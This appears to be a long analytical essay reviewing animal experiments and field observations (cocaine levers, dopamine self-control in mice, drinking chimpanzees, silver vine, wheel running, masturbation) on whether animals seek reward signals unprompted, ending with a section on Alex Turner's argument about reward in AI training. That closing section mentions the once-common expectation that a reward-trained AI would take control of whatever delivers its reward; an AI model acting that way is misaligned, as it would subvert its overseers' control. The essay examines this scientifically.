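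The 30 rats began to favour the cocaine lever only on the ninth day, and the preference became statistically reliable on the eleventh. If they completed all their trials, they would have had about six doses a day, or nearly 50 before they showed a preference. By contrast, rats with electrodes in the best places were pressing steadily within a minute or two of their first pulse. But the rats that could get only saccharin also took until the seventh day to show a reliable preference, even though rats like sweet tastes from birth. So the delay probably reflects how slowly the rats learned about the levers with 12 trials a day, rather than a slowly growing desire for cocaine.

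Deneau's monkey study comes closer to a fair test because the salt water and the dummy lever controlled for curiosity. But the only sign that the lever now delivered a drug was the coloured light, which meant nothing to a monkey with no drug history. The researchers also don't report whether the monkeys pressed the lever sooner or more often when the light changed. Their stated aim was to find out what a monkey would do after triggering its first injection.

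None of these experiments shows an animal seeking a drug before its first dose. Accident, curiosity, food training, raisins and free injections can explain every first dose, and learning can explain the heavy use that followed. But the experiments would probably have given the same results even if the animals had wanted the drugs from the start, because they had no way to recognise the drugs.

Animals with drug experience might provide a better test. Suppose a monkey has learned that a blue light marks the working lever for several different drugs. The experimenter offers it two new levers in a new place. The lever marked by a blue light delivers an unfamiliar drug, and the one marked by a green light delivers nothing. If the monkey goes to the blue light first, it has used a clue to find an untried route to the reward signal. The monkey that took THC after cocaine does not show this because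 it may just have been continuing a habit. Even in the better test, the blue light might attract the monkey only because drugs had followed it before. The experimenter would have to show that the monkey chose the lever for what it expected to get.

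## Experiments on dopamine changes that animals produce themselves

An animal's brain releases dopamine even without an electrode, drug or obvious reward. If an animal can raise its own dopamine, it has been able to do so all its life and doesn't need an experimenter to show it how.

Two experiments on mice seem to conflict on whether animals seek reward signals. In one, mice learned to raise their dopamine when this earned them sugar water, and stopped when the sugar stopped. In the other, mice in an empty arena tended to repeat whichever movements had come with the most dopamine.

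### Mice that raised their dopamine for sugar

In *Reinforcement learning links spontaneous cortical dopamine impulses to reward*, Foo, Lozada and colleagues (2021) measured dopamine in a part of the mouse cortex that processes touch. They implanted cells that change colour slightly when dopamine reaches them, and watched these cells through a thinned patch of skull. The mouse could run on a disk while its head was held in place.

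Seven of the mice had never been in the apparatus and got no food, drink or signal there. Their dopamine still rose in bursts, about once every 140 seconds. The bursts lasted 12 seconds on average and were almost unrelated to how fast the mouse was running.

Foo and colleagues then tested whether mice could control these changes. They kept nine mice short of water and gave each an hour a day in the apparatus, this time with a spout to lick. On the first day the spout was dry. On the second and third days, a computer checked the dopamine level four times a second and released a drop of sugar water whenever the level passed a threshold. The threshold started at 80% of the average size of the first day's bursts. It rose after every drop and gradually fell if no more drops followed, so a mouse had to keep raising its dopamine to keep getting sugar water. The mice were given no light or sound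 as feedback on their dopamine level.

| Day | Sugar water | Background dopamine level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Steady |
| 2 | When dopamine passed the threshold | No significant change |
| 3 | When dopamine passed the threshold | Rose over the hour |
| 4 | None | No significant change |
| 5 (three mice) | When dopamine passed the threshold | Rose again |
| 6 | None | No rise |

On the third day the bursts also became larger and more frequent, and they lasted 43 seconds on average. On the first day, dopamine typically began to rise about 11 seconds after the mouse started licking the dry spout, but by the third day it began to rise about 5 seconds before the licking started.

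Sugar can itself raise dopamine, so one drop might have pushed the level over the threshold and triggered the next drop without the mouse learning anything. Merely expecting sugar in the apparatus might also have raised a mouse's dopamine. To check for these effects, Foo and colleagues gave three other mice sugar at random times, about once a minute on average. Dopamine did not rise in these mice, which suggests that the link between dopamine and sugar was essential to the rise in the others. But with only three mice, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise.

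### Whether the mice wanted the dopamine

The mice seem to have raised their dopamine to get sugar, much as a rat presses a lever to get food. On the fourth day, they had just spent an hour successfully raising it, and the only change was that the sugar was missing. If they had valued the dopamine itself, we would expect them to have kept raising it at least somewhat. Instead, the background level returned to normal, and the bursts became smaller over the hour.

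On the first day, the background level stayed flat for the whole hour. If each burst had strengthened whatever the mouse had done or thought just before it, bursts should have become more common even without sugar. Foo and colleagues also recorded mice without a spout on four successive days, which could have revealed a slower increase, but the main text gives no day-by-day figures.

However, dopamine in the touch area of the cortex may not be a reward signal, because the best evidence that dopamine strengthens behaviour comes from the striatum. Foo and colleagues cite anatomical work showing that the dopamine neurons that reach the touch area do not send branches to the striatum, so a mouse could raise dopamine in the touch area without raising it in the striatum. If so, the mice's indifference to the dopamine is weak evidence about whether they would seek a real reward signal.

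David Kleinfeld, who led the research, writes in The Conversation article *Researchers trained mice to control seemingly random bursts of dopamine* that his group still needs to connect the findings with the parts of the brain known to signal with dopamine.

It is also unclear what the mice learned to do. Foo and colleagues think the mice can sense their own dopamine level, since they learned without any outside signal that tracked it. In an earlier experiment by another group, animals could not learn to control activity in their visual cortex without a sound to guide them.

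But a mouse would not need to sense its dopamine to learn this task. Under the ordinary update rule, sugar strengthens whatever came shortly before it, including any brain activity that happened to raise dopamine. The mice might have learned to tense a muscle, move their whiskers or think about sugar. Foo and colleagues measured only running and licking, and neither explained the changes in dopamine well.

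A more direct test would measure dopamine in a mouse's striatum and release sugar only while the level stayed low. A mouse that learned to keep its dopamine low would be giving up some of the signal to get sugar. If it failed to learn, this might only be because expecting sugar raises dopamine. Researchers already make similar comparisons between food and artificial stimulation. In *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, mice learned to press levers for a drop of fat solution or a burst of light that activated their dopamine neurons, and individual mice differed in which they preferred.

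Foo and colleagues suggest that the spontaneous bursts instead make an animal search for food when nothing around it predicts any. On this view, a burst falsely signals that a reward is near. Kleinfeld says it may give the animal hope that something is "out there", but his group had not yet tested whether bursts cause mice to explore. If they do, that would be another reason to think the first pulse simply made Olds's rats search.

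### Small movements in an empty arena

In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (2023), Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues measured dopamine in the outer part of the upper striatum, where it is much more likely to act as a reward signal. They put each of 14 mice alone in a dark, empty, round arena for half an hour. A depth camera filmed the mouse, and a computer program divided its behaviour into short units, such as a rear, a turn or a pause, which the researchers call syllables. The mice commonly used 37 syllables, and a typical one lasted about 0.4 seconds.

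Nearly every syllable came with a brief rise in dopamine. These rises were about as large as those seen when a hungry mouse found chocolate, although the comparison relies on only ten recordings of chocolate-eating. A mouse in an empty arena therefore constantly gets dopamine bursts of roughly the same size as those from food, and it can affect how many it gets by choosing its movements.

The size of the dopamine rise varied even between two instances of the same syllable. The mouse used a syllable more over the next few minutes after an unusually large rise, and less after a small one. The effect was mostly limited to that syllable and did not extend to those just before or after it. For a few seconds after a large rise, the mouse's choice of movements also became less predictable.

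Markowitz and colleagues found no such link between dopamine and later behaviour in the neighbouring inner part of the upper striatum. This is another reason to doubt that dopamine in the cortex, which is much further away, had the same function in Foo's experiment.

The recordings alone can't show that dopamine caused the mice to repeat a movement. Perhaps the brain releases more dopamine during movements that the mouse is already inclined to repeat. Markowitz and colleagues therefore used 20 mice whose dopamine neurons responded to light, and 12 control mice whose neurons did not. For each mouse they chose six target syllables and tested them one at a time over three days:

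- On the first day, they counted how often the mouse used the target.
- On the second, the computer gave a quarter-second pulse of light on 75% of the occasions when it detected the target.
- On the third, they counted again without light.

The researchers had adjusted the light pulse in other mice so that it released about as much dopamine as an ordinary syllable did. Mice with light-sensitive neurons performed the target syllable more often than control mice did, and the increase carried over to the third day. The pulse did not change the movement already under way, so it was not simply forcing the mouse to move.

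The effect varied a lot between mice. Only nine of the 20 increased their use of the targets by more than the most improved control mouse did. Mice whose natural dopamine rises better predicted their later behaviour also tended to learn more from the light.

In a smaller experiment with five mice, Markowitz and colleagues gave the pulse only when a mouse performed the target unusually fast, and the mice later performed it faster. When the researchers gave the pulse for slow versions instead, the mice slowed down.

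### What "as if to maximize dopamine" means

Markowitz and colleagues conclude that mice put their movements together "as if to maximize dopamine". The phrase comes from a computer model that learns by the same kind of rule as the learner with stored values. In the model, the syllable the mouse is performing is the current state, the next syllable is the action, and the size of the dopamine rise is the reward. The model keeps a value for each possible next syllable and chooses between them with the formula

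$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_s(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q_s(b)/\tau}}$$

Here $Q_s(a)$ is the value of moving from syllable *s* to syllable *a*, and the sum covers all possible next syllables. The number $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. Suppose there are ten possible next syllables, each with a value of 1, and $\tau$ is 1. The model chooses each 10% of the time. If light pulses raise the value of one syllable to 2, the model chooses it 23% of the time. If $\tau$ then rises to 2, that share falls to 15%.

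Markowitz and colleagues fed the model the ten most common syllables and the dopamine rises from their recordings. The resulting table of values resembled the real mice's pattern of moving from one syllable to another. The match was better than with dopamine readings shuffled in time. It was best when a large dopamine rise also briefly increased $\tau$, an increase that corresponds to the few seconds of less predictable behaviour.

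A related model used a mouse's earlier dopamine rises to predict how often the mouse would use each syllable. The predictions typically had a correlation of 0.20 with what the mice did, compared with 0.04 when the researchers shifted the dopamine readings in time or replaced them with random numbers. So dopamine influenced the mice's behaviour, but most of the variation had other causes.

The model also treats the dopamine rise as the reward itself. It fitted the data better than Markowitz and colleagues' alternative, which treated dopamine as a prediction error, but they accept that other prediction-error models would be consistent with their results. The distinction affects what it would mean for an animal to "maximize" dopamine. Prediction errors shrink with learning, so an animal trying to maximize them would have to keep surprising itself, but it can learn from them without doing so.

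We also don't know why some movements came with more dopamine than others. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that the dopamine could be part of the brain's plan for which movements to make next, mark a movement that was unexpected in its context, or reflect a difference between what the mouse expected to see, smell or feel and what it actually sensed. They also consider that the brain may mistake random changes in dopamine for reward, and cite Foo's experiment in support. They think this is less likely because the mice's behaviour changed in a characteristic way over each session.

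### Being shaped by a signal and aiming at it

Suppose a mouse rears and turns equally often, but rearing releases more dopamine. The dopamine strengthens rearing, so after an hour the mouse rears more and gets more dopamine than it did at the start. An observer could calculate which mix of movements would produce the most dopamine and find that the mouse's behaviour was shifting towards that mix. But the mouse need not have predicted how much dopamine any movement would bring, or have had any idea of dopamine.

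A mouse that aimed at the signal might behave the same way in this arena. Like the reward planner, it would predict how much of the signal each movement would bring and choose accordingly. The phrase "as if to maximize dopamine" accurately describes both mice. It describes how the behaviour changes over time, but not whether the animal represents the signal as a goal.

In the light experiment, the mice's use of the target syllable rose quickly to a higher rate and then stayed there, which favours shaping. A mouse trying to get as much dopamine as possible should have performed the target at almost every opportunity, whereas a learner that uses the formula above would settle at a moderately higher rate. But this is weak evidence, because the light added only about as much dopamine as an ordinary movement, and a mouse that wants dopamine might also want other things.

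In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023) examined how such learning unfolds in more detail. They independently ran a similar experiment, with a motion sensor on the mouse's head and light aimed at a different group of dopamine neurons. In 15 mice, a 0.6-second train of light pulses activated these neurons whenever the mouse made a chosen movement. Ten control mice had neurons that did not respond to light.

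The mice's behavior began to change after only 10 to 15 bursts of light. At first they did more of the target movement, similar movements, and whatever they had tended to do in the second or so before the light. Movements that usually came after the light did not increase. With more practice, the mice narrowed their behavior to the target movement, which became the one they performed most.

Tang and colleagues then required two movements in order, but allowed other movements in between. Of 15 mice, 14 eventually learned this. The slow learners were mice whose two movements had originally come far apart in time. These mice first refined the second movement, which came just before the light. They often improved suddenly once the gap between the movements fell below about two to four seconds.

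We would expect these results if dopamine strengthens whatever came shortly before it. A mouse that had worked out the rule could have gone straight to performing the two movements together. But the results do not rule out that the mice were trying to get the light, because a mouse that did not know what caused it might also start by repeating whatever it had just done.

Tang and colleagues broke the link between movement and light by giving the mice bursts of light at random times, at the same average rate as before. The mice then performed the target movement less, but this result also doesn't show whether they had been seeking the stimulation. They would have had no reason to keep making the movement for that purpose. The same drop would be expected if dopamine had only been shaping their behavior, because random bursts would strengthen many different movements and the target would lose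 its advantage.

### An experiment that could separate the two

To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to change what a movement would lead to without letting the signal follow that movement. A purely shaped animal would carry on as before, while an animal that aims at the signal could use what it had learned elsewhere. Markowitz's method would make such an experiment possible:

1. In the arena, every rear produces a tone and every left turn produces a click. There are no light pulses.
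2. In a different box, with the mouse held still, the experimenter plays both sounds. A light pulse that activates the mouse's dopamine neurons follows every tone but never follows a click.
3. The mouse returns to the arena, where there are now no sounds or pulses, and the experimenter counts its rears and left turns.

For half the mice, the pulse would follow the click instead, in case mice prefer one of the sounds or movements. No mouse would have received a pulse after rearing or turning, so the pulses could not have strengthened either movement directly. If the mice still favoured the movement whose sound had come before a pulse, they must have combined two things they had learned separately.

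Such mice might still want only the sound, because cues that accompany dopamine stimulation can become powerful. In *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement*, rats worked for bursts of light that stimulated their dopamine neurons even without a cue, but learned faster and worked much harder when a cue came with each burst. The experimenter would therefore also need to make the pulse itself less desirable before the last step, without playing the sound. If the mice then stopped favouring the movement, this would be good evidence that they had been aiming at the pulse.

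Making the pulse less desirable may be difficult. An experimenter can make food less desirable by letting the animal eat its fill. Rossi and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their lever-pressing mice and found no sign that the mice could get their fill of stimulation. Experimenters could instead make the mice feel sick after some free pulses, but a mouse may not connect sickness with something it can't taste.

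Even a clear positive result would not show unprompted seeking, because the mice would already have received many pulses in the second step.

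## Field observations: alcohol, plants, running wheels and masturbation

In the laboratory, people put the lever, the drug or the electrode within the animal's reach. Wild animals sometimes find things that affect the brain without people providing them. If they go to these things before they have felt the effects, that could be evidence of unprompted seeking. But food, an attractive smell, an accident or another animal's example could also explain the first visit.

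### Chimpanzees drinking palm wine

At Bossou in Guinea, villagers tap raffia palms by fixing a plastic container near the top of the tree. The sap that drips into it ferments quickly. The villagers collect it every morning and evening and leave the trees unguarded in between. Chimpanzees then climb up, crumple leaves into a sponge, dip it into the container and suck out the sap.

*Tools to tipple* (Hockings, Bryson-Morrison and colleagues, 2015) reports 20 occasions between 1995 and 2012 when researchers saw chimpanzees drink the sap. Several animals often drank on the same occasion, so there were 51 individual bouts in total. Thirteen chimpanzees drank, and one adult male accounted for 14 of the bouts. Researchers never saw the other 13 chimpanzees over the age of three drink any. The behaviour was rare. In one 12-month period, observers saw it three times in 1,673 hours.

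The sap contained 3.1% alcohol on average and 6.9% at most. Adults dipped their sponges about nine times a minute, and a typical bout lasted ten to eleven minutes. If each dip yielded 10 ml, an adult drank about a litre per bout, with as much alcohol as a litre of weak beer. Some chimpanzees seemed drunk, and some rested straight afterwards, but researchers rarely recorded their behaviour both before and after drinking.

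A chimpanzee's first drink has several ordinary explanations. The sap is about 10% sugar, so it tastes sweet even when it has fermented. Wild chimpanzees commonly use leaves to soak up water, so the technique was not new. They could also copy each other, because some took turns at the same container while others waited nearby. Hockings and colleagues think the behaviour probably spread partly through social learning. They rule out the possibility that local people had given the chimpanzees alcohol.

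Hockings and colleagues conclude only that alcohol does not put these chimpanzees off. They suggest offering both fermenting and non-fermenting sap to find out whether alcohol attracts the animals. The two saps would need to be equally sweet, because yeast uses up sugar as it makes alcohol. The test should also separate each animal's first choice from its later ones, which could depend on how the alcohol had made it feel.

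### Why the smell of alcohol might attract a sober animal

The biologist Robert Dudley has proposed that primates evolved an attraction to alcohol because it helped them find food. Yeasts in ripe fruit turn some of the sugar into ethanol, the alcohol in drinks. The ethanol evaporates and drifts away from the tree. An animal that followed the smell would reach ripe fruit sooner, and the taste might then confirm that the fruit was sugary or stimulate the animal's appetite. Natural selection would therefore favour animals that liked the smell and taste. Dudley calls this the "drunken monkey" hypothesis and thinks it may help explain why people drink.

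If he is right, a monkey that has never felt the effects of alcohol could still head straight for a fermenting drink. It would be responding to a smell that led its ancestors to sugar, much as rats short of sodium respond to a salty taste. This would look very much like unprompted drug seeking, but the monkey need not want to be drunk or know that it will be. Other researchers suggest that the benefit came from the calories in the alcohol itself, according to *The Promise of an Evolutionary Perspective of Alcohol Consumption*. That would also make alcohol attractive as food.

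Dudley and his colleagues have since measured how much alcohol wild chimpanzees get from fruit (*Ethanol ingestion via frugivory in wild chimpanzees*, Maro, Sandel and colleagues, 2025). They tested ripe fruit from 20 plant species at Ngogo in Uganda and Taï in Côte d'Ivoire. The average, weighted by how long chimpanzees spend eating each species, was about 0.3% ethanol by weight at both sites. A chimpanzee eats about 4.5 kg of fruit a day, so it would take in about 14 g of ethanol, or 1.4 standard drinks. Adjusted for body weight, this would be like a 70-kg person having more than two drinks a day. *Human Evolution and Dietary Ethanol* nonetheless describes the intake of the Ngogo chimpanzees as too low to make them drunk.

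The fruits of the six species tested at Taï averaged 0.18% ethanol, or 0.31% when weighted by feeding time, so the chimpanzees spent more time eating the species that contained more alcohol. A preference for ripe, sugary fruit could produce the same pattern even if they weren't seeking alcohol. Some individual fruits contained almost no alcohol, and Maro and colleagues acknowledge that chimpanzees could be picking out the more alcoholic fruits or avoiding them.

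Spider monkeys in Panama provide slightly more direct evidence. Campbell, Maro and colleagues (2022), in *Dietary ethanol ingestion by free-ranging spider monkeys (Ateles geoffroyi)*, collected fruits that the monkeys had partly eaten and dropped. The pulp typically contained 1 to 2% ethanol, and five of six urine samples contained substances that the body makes when it processes alcohol. The monkeys had not eaten significantly more of the fruits with more ethanol, but any fruit they liked enough to finish would be missing from the sample.

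Other mammals' responses to alcohol vary. Maro and colleagues cite research in which levels above 1% seemed to deter Egyptian fruit bats, whereas a captive aye-aye and slow loris preferred stronger artificial nectar, up to 4 or 5%. Wild slow lorises drink fermented nectar from the bertam palm in Malaysia, as do pen-tailed treeshrews, which a team led by Frank Wiens described in 2008. This nectar averages 0.6% alcohol but can reach 3.8%. According to *Alcohol discrimination and preferences in two species of nectar-feeding primate*, the nectar made up 41% of the slow lorises' observed feeding, although they probably did not drink enough to become intoxicated. It is also about 10% sugar, so we can't tell from an animal's visits to the flowers whether it wants the alcohol or the sugar.

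Because fruit contains alcohol, it is also hard to find a wild chimpanzee that has had no earlier contact with the drug. Palm sap is probably a stronger dose of something the animal has eaten since it was weaned. The amounts in fruit may have been too small to notice, though nobody has shown this. If they were, the sap could still provide the first noticeable effect. The chimpanzees at Bossou were certainly more experienced than Deneau's monkeys were when the pump first delivered a drug.

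Genetics provides good evidence that exposure to alcohol is old. About 10 million years ago, a common ancestor of humans and the African apes acquired a mutation that made one of its digestive enzymes break down ethanol 40 times faster. The mutation would have helped the animal eat fermenting fruit safely. It is not evidence that intoxication was useful, because breaking down ethanol in the gut leaves less of it to reach the brain.

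### Drunken elephants

People have long said that African elephants get drunk on the fermenting fruit of the marula tree. A French naturalist heard this from his Zulu guides around 1839. Morris, Humphreys and Reynolds (2006) made two calculations in *Myth, Marula, and Elephant* to test whether the claim was plausible.

The first calculation scales up from a 70-kg person, who needs about 90 ml of pure alcohol to become obviously drunk. A 3,000-kg elephant has about 21 times as much blood, so it would need about 1.9 litres. An elephant that ate nothing but marula might eat 714 fruits in a day. Each fruit would then have to contain 38 ml of liquid at 7% alcohol, but the average marula has a volume of only about 22 ml, including the stone.

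The second calculation starts from how much an elephant eats. Morris and colleagues assumed that fruit made up about half of the elephant's diet and contained 3% alcohol, which they considered unrealistically high. The elephant would then get about 0.3 g of alcohol per kilogram of body weight over the day, roughly half of what it would need.

The first calculation is less decisive than it looks because it uses the blood alcohol level at which people are obviously drunk, 0.15 g per 100 ml. An earlier experiment found that elephants were affected at 0.05 to 0.1 g. At 0.05 g, each marula would need to contain only about 13 ml of the 7% liquid, which would fit inside the fruit. But 7% is far above the 0.04 to 0.72% that researchers had measured in the fruit of 18 other species, and the elephant would have to keep all the alcohol in its blood until the end of the day.

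Morris and colleagues also admit that almost nothing was known about how elephants process alcohol. Tsavo Trust, a conservation organisation, points to later genetic research suggesting that elephants lack the mutation that lets African apes break down alcohol quickly, so they may need less of it to get drunk. Although elephants are unlikely to get drunk, it remains possible.

Elephants eat marula anyway, stripping the tree's bark and branches as well as taking its fruit, so even a drunk elephant would not be good evidence of unprompted seeking. Captive elephants in South Africa also used smells that included ethanol to choose the marula fruits with the most sugar, as Dudley's hypothesis predicts.

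### Cats and silver vine

Cats rub their faces on silver vine, a plant long popular in Japan as a treat for cats, and roll about on it. They respond to catnip in much the same way, though they get no food from either plant. According to *Feral Cat Responses to Silver Vine* (Tay, Du and colleagues, 2026), the first scientific report of the behaviour dates from 1906, when neighbourhood cats ravaged silver vine that an arboretum had grown from imported Chinese seed. Nobody had offered those cats the plant, and they had probably never come across it before.

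Silver vine seems to affect the brain's opioid system, which morphine also acts on. In 2021, Reiko Uenoyama and her colleagues identified the plant's main active substance as nepetalactol. When cats smelled it, their blood contained more beta-endorphin, an opioid the body makes itself. A drug that blocks opioid receptors suppressed the rubbing. Cats don't respond if they swallow nepetalactol without smelling it.

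The response is heritable. *Dealing With Stress in Cats* reports that 20 to 60% of cats respond to catnip and up to 90% to silver vine, and that the response grows stronger as a cat matures. Tay and colleagues tested 12 unowned cats they had trapped at rubbish tips in Western Australia. They left half a gram of powder on a scouring pad in each cat's pen for about two hours. Between 70 and 80% of the cats responded to each of three silver vine products. Few of them had probably met silver vine before, so learning probably doesn't explain the response.

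Silver vine may be the clearest natural example of an animal going to something that acts on its reward system but provides neither food nor a mate. But it does not pass the fair test, because the smell that leads the cat to the plant is also the drug, so a cat following the scent is already inhaling it. The cat may come closer because it wants more of what it has just received, or because it was born attracted to the smell. Neither explanation requires the cat to have wanted opioid activity before its first sniff.

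Cats also lose interest quickly. In *Assessing the safety and suitability of using silver vine*, a typical bout lasted about 90 seconds, and cats with prolonged free access to an extract of the plant stopped responding. The study found no evidence that silver vine is addictive. Olds's rat, by contrast, pressed a pedal for 26 hours. If cats were trying to maximize the opioid signal, we might expect them to spend longer with the plant, although the effect may wear off temporarily no matter how much they sniff.

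Researchers disagree about whether the behaviour is useful. Uenoyama's group has argued that rubbing spreads nepetalactol over the fur, where it repels mosquitoes. *Behavioral differences among domestic cats in the response to cat-attracting plants* instead describes the response as an apparent accident, in which substances that the plants make to protect themselves from insects also happen to affect cats. Silver vine is more like a laboratory drug if the response is an accident. But if rubbing protects cats from mosquitoes, natural selection could have made the smell attractive, as it did the taste of sugar.

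### Mice that run in a wheel outdoors

Running in a wheel gives a mouse no external reward. Pet and laboratory mice run in wheels for hours, but they might do so because they live in cages. To test this, Meijer and Robbers (2014), in *Wheel running in the wild*, put wheels outdoors in two places where wild mice live, a green urban area and dunes closed to the public. Animals up to the size of a rat could come and go freely. A tray of food attracted them, and a camera filmed each visit.

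Meijer and Robbers recorded 734 runs by mice in the urban area in the first two years and 232 in the dunes over 20 months. Most runs were short, but a fifth lasted more than a minute and the longest lasted 18 minutes. Shrews, rats, frogs and slugs also turned the wheels. Some of these animals seemed to do it by accident, but mice and some of the shrews, rats and frogs left the wheel and got back in within minutes.

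Mice might have run because of the food, so Meijer and Robbers removed it from the urban site for more than a year. They still recorded 62 runs by mice. In 36 of these, the mouse was so small that it was probably too young to have visited the site when it had food. The share of visits that included running also rose by 42%.

This is good evidence that wild mice will run in a wheel without a food reward, but weaker evidence that they came for the wheel. Runs at the urban site fell from about 30 a month with food to about four without it, so most of the earlier runners had probably come to eat and then found the wheel. The rise in the share of visits with running could simply mean that mice interested only in food had stopped coming. Meijer and Robbers also don't say how many different mice ran, so one or two young mice could account for many of the 36 runs.

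A young mouse's first run is also easy to explain without a desire for a reward signal. Mice explore new objects, and a mouse that steps into a wheel will make it turn. If running feels good, or triggers a reward signal in some other way, the mouse will go back. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz reported that escaped rodents already familiar with wheels would get into any they could reach, as we would expect after first contact. A second wheel, locked in place, would have been a useful control for curiosity.

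It is also uncertain whether wheel running counts as direct access. Nobody measured dopamine or any other reward signal in these mice. Running may itself be a natural reward, because a young mouse that enjoys it gets exercise and learns its way around. Researchers have also proposed that wheel running is a form of play, an attempt to escape or a response to hunger. Little can be inferred from movement alone, since nearly everything Markowitz's mice did in an empty arena came with a rise in dopamine.

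### Masturbation

Masturbation is perhaps the strongest candidate for an animal producing its own reward signal without technology. The animal gets at least some of the stimulation of mating without a mate. It needs only its own body, not a drug, plant, wheel or electrode, so this source of reward is available throughout its life.

Brindle, Ferguson-Gow and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of masturbation is associated with postcopulatory selection and pathogen avoidance*, gathered reports on primates from nearly 400 sources, including 246 publications and 150 questionnaires and personal communications from primatologists and zookeepers. They had data on 105 species. Among studies that recorded whether the behaviour occurred, the share that found it was:

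| | Wild | Captive |
|---|---|---|
| Males | 73% | 87% |
| Females | 35% | 75% |

So captivity alone can't explain masturbation. The true shares are probably lower, since people are more likely to report seeing masturbation than not seeing it. The behaviour is also easier to miss in females.

Birds also masturbate, usually by rubbing against an object such as a twig. In *The Evolution of Masturbation in Birds*, Heys, Arbuckle and colleagues (2026) collected more than 200 records covering 120 species and found that wild birds were more likely to masturbate than captive ones. This suggests that masturbation is not only a problem of lonely pets, but the comparison is not very reliable. The records came from publications, surveys, online forums and videos, and people are unlikely to report that a wild bird did not masturbate. Of the records that gave the bird's age, 97% of those for adults and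 all of those for juveniles were of birds that masturbated, which suggests that many people recorded an age only when they had seen the behavior.

Juveniles still matter here because an animal that masturbates before it has ever mated can't be trying to recover a pleasure it knows from mating. Heys and colleagues mention that young spectacled parrotlets, a species of small parrot, masturbate, possibly to practise for mating.

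But an animal may not be seeking a reward signal the first time it masturbates. Primates constantly groom themselves and handle their own bodies, so they are likely to touch their genitals by accident. If this triggers a reward signal, the ordinary update rule would make them do it again. A young bird could also have an inborn tendency to make mating movements, and direct them at a twig because there is no mate. In both cases, the animal would discover that the act triggers a reward signal before it had any reason to look for one there. After that, it may well masturbate for the feeling. Brindle and colleagues think the immediate cause is easy to identify, because genital stimulation is pleasurable with or without a partner.

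Masturbation is therefore good evidence that once animals find a way to get a reward signal without the natural reward, they will use it, but much weaker evidence that they search for one.

### Whether a biological function settles what the animal wants

One objection to all these examples is that the behaviour may be useful. If masturbation helps an animal reproduce, for instance, the animal is not cheating its reward system, and the stimulation could be a natural reward like any other.

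There is some evidence for this in male primates. Brindle and colleagues used the primate family tree to test whether masturbation had evolved together with two other traits. One was a mating system in which females mate with several males, so sperm from different males compete. Masturbation could help a male compete by removing old sperm or by making him quicker to ejaculate when he mates. The other was sexually transmitted infections, which ejaculation might help flush out.

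They measured the evidence with a log Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit linked and independent evolution. Values above 2 count as positive support for linked evolution, and values above 10 as very strong support. In males, the result was 2.44 for mating system and 11.25 for infections. In females, both values were negative.

The link with infections may be weaker than it appears. Brindle and colleagues counted a species as one that masturbates if they found a single report of it, and closely studied species are more likely to have both such a report and a recorded infection. Masturbation was not related to testes size, which is another sign of competition between males, or to climates where infections in general are more common.

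In some species, the timing of masturbation suggests that it has a function. In *The Adaptive Function of Masturbation in a Promiscuous African Ground Squirrel*, Waterman (2010) reports that wild male Cape ground squirrels in Namibia masturbated mostly after mating. Dominant males, which mate more than subordinates, also masturbated more, so a lack of partners doesn't explain the behavior. Waterman suggests that it is a form of grooming that protects against infection.

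However, we can't infer an animal's motive from a behaviour's function. Natural selection can favour masturbation in ground squirrels because it prevents bacterial infection, while each squirrel does it because it feels good or because it has an urge to. Brindle and colleagues make the same distinction, and note that arousal could be how a useful behaviour comes about. They define masturbation by what the animal does and treat its motives as a "black box". Similarly, a cat that rubs itself on silver vine may get fewer mosquito bites without rubbing for that reason.

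This reply is right, but it doesn't make the behaviour evidence of seeking a reward signal, because the animal's own pleasure is only one of several possible motives. If the behaviour has a function, that also weakens the case for unprompted seeking in particular, because natural selection could have made the first act innate. A squirrel may be born with a tendency to groom itself this way, just as a primate may be born with a liking for the smell of ethanol.

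### Before the first recorded act

The most serious limit of the field evidence is that we don't know what the animals had done before anyone saw them, so the first recorded act is very unlikely to be the first. In one year at Bossou, observers watched for more than 500 hours for each drinking session they saw, so a chimpanzee could easily have drunk sap many times before it first appeared in the records. Nobody knew the histories of the cats from the rubbish tips or had tracked the wild mice from birth. Brindle and colleagues compared whole species, so their data can't show how any individual began masturbating.

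Even if we knew that an animal had never tried a route before, we would need to know what it had seen. A young chimpanzee that goes straight to a container of palm sap may have watched its mother drink. Watching her might give it a fair clue to a new route, as discussed at the start, but it could also show it only where to find something sweet.

Researchers could fill some of these gaps by following known individuals from birth. They could film young primates continuously to see whether the first deliberate masturbation came after accidental contact during grooming or play. If accidental contact always came first, and the behaviour became more common only afterwards, learning would be enough to explain it. If some animals began without such contact, that would rule out this kind of learning, but an inborn movement would look the same on film as an attempt to get a reward signal.

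## The argument that AI systems do not automatically pursue reward

In 2022 Alex Turner published an essay titled "Reward is not the optimization target". At the time, many people expected that an AI system trained by reward would, once clever enough, try to get as much reward as it could, if necessary by taking control of whatever delivered it. Turner, who had written his PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning (training by reward), had believed this too, but came to think it does not follow from how the training works.

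Turner accepts that reward strongly influences what a system ends up wanting. He claims a trained system probably won't value its reward signal for its own sake and above everything else. He also thinks designers should not treat reward as a measure of how good an outcome is, because all it does is change the system that receives it.

### What Turner means by a reward optimizer

A reward optimizer, in Turner's sense, must reliably prefer getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. An agent that gets a lot of reward but lacks this preference is not a reward optimizer. For example, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward signal that normally comes from pizza without eating any than eat pizza and get no signal.

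The definition is about choices, so the agent need not plan or have any idea of reward. But we can apply it only where pursuing reward and doing the task lead to different choices. A rat that finds a hundred seeds also gets a hundred reward signals, so we can't tell whether it would rather give up the seeds or the signals. Monkeys that inject themselves with cocaine until they die come close to meeting the definition, but only after they have first experienced the drug.

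### From pizza to the trash robot

Turner starts from credit assignment. Suppose you go out for pizza with friends. The first bite triggers a reward signal, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. You may have thought that it would be fun to see your friends, that the pizza shop was close, and that you should take out your wallet because you had just ordered. You will be more likely to think and act like that next time, even though none of these thoughts was about reward.

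If you had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too. Someone who often thought this way could gradually come to do things for the sake of reward. Turner accepts that this can happen but argues that reward does not produce such thoughts by itself.

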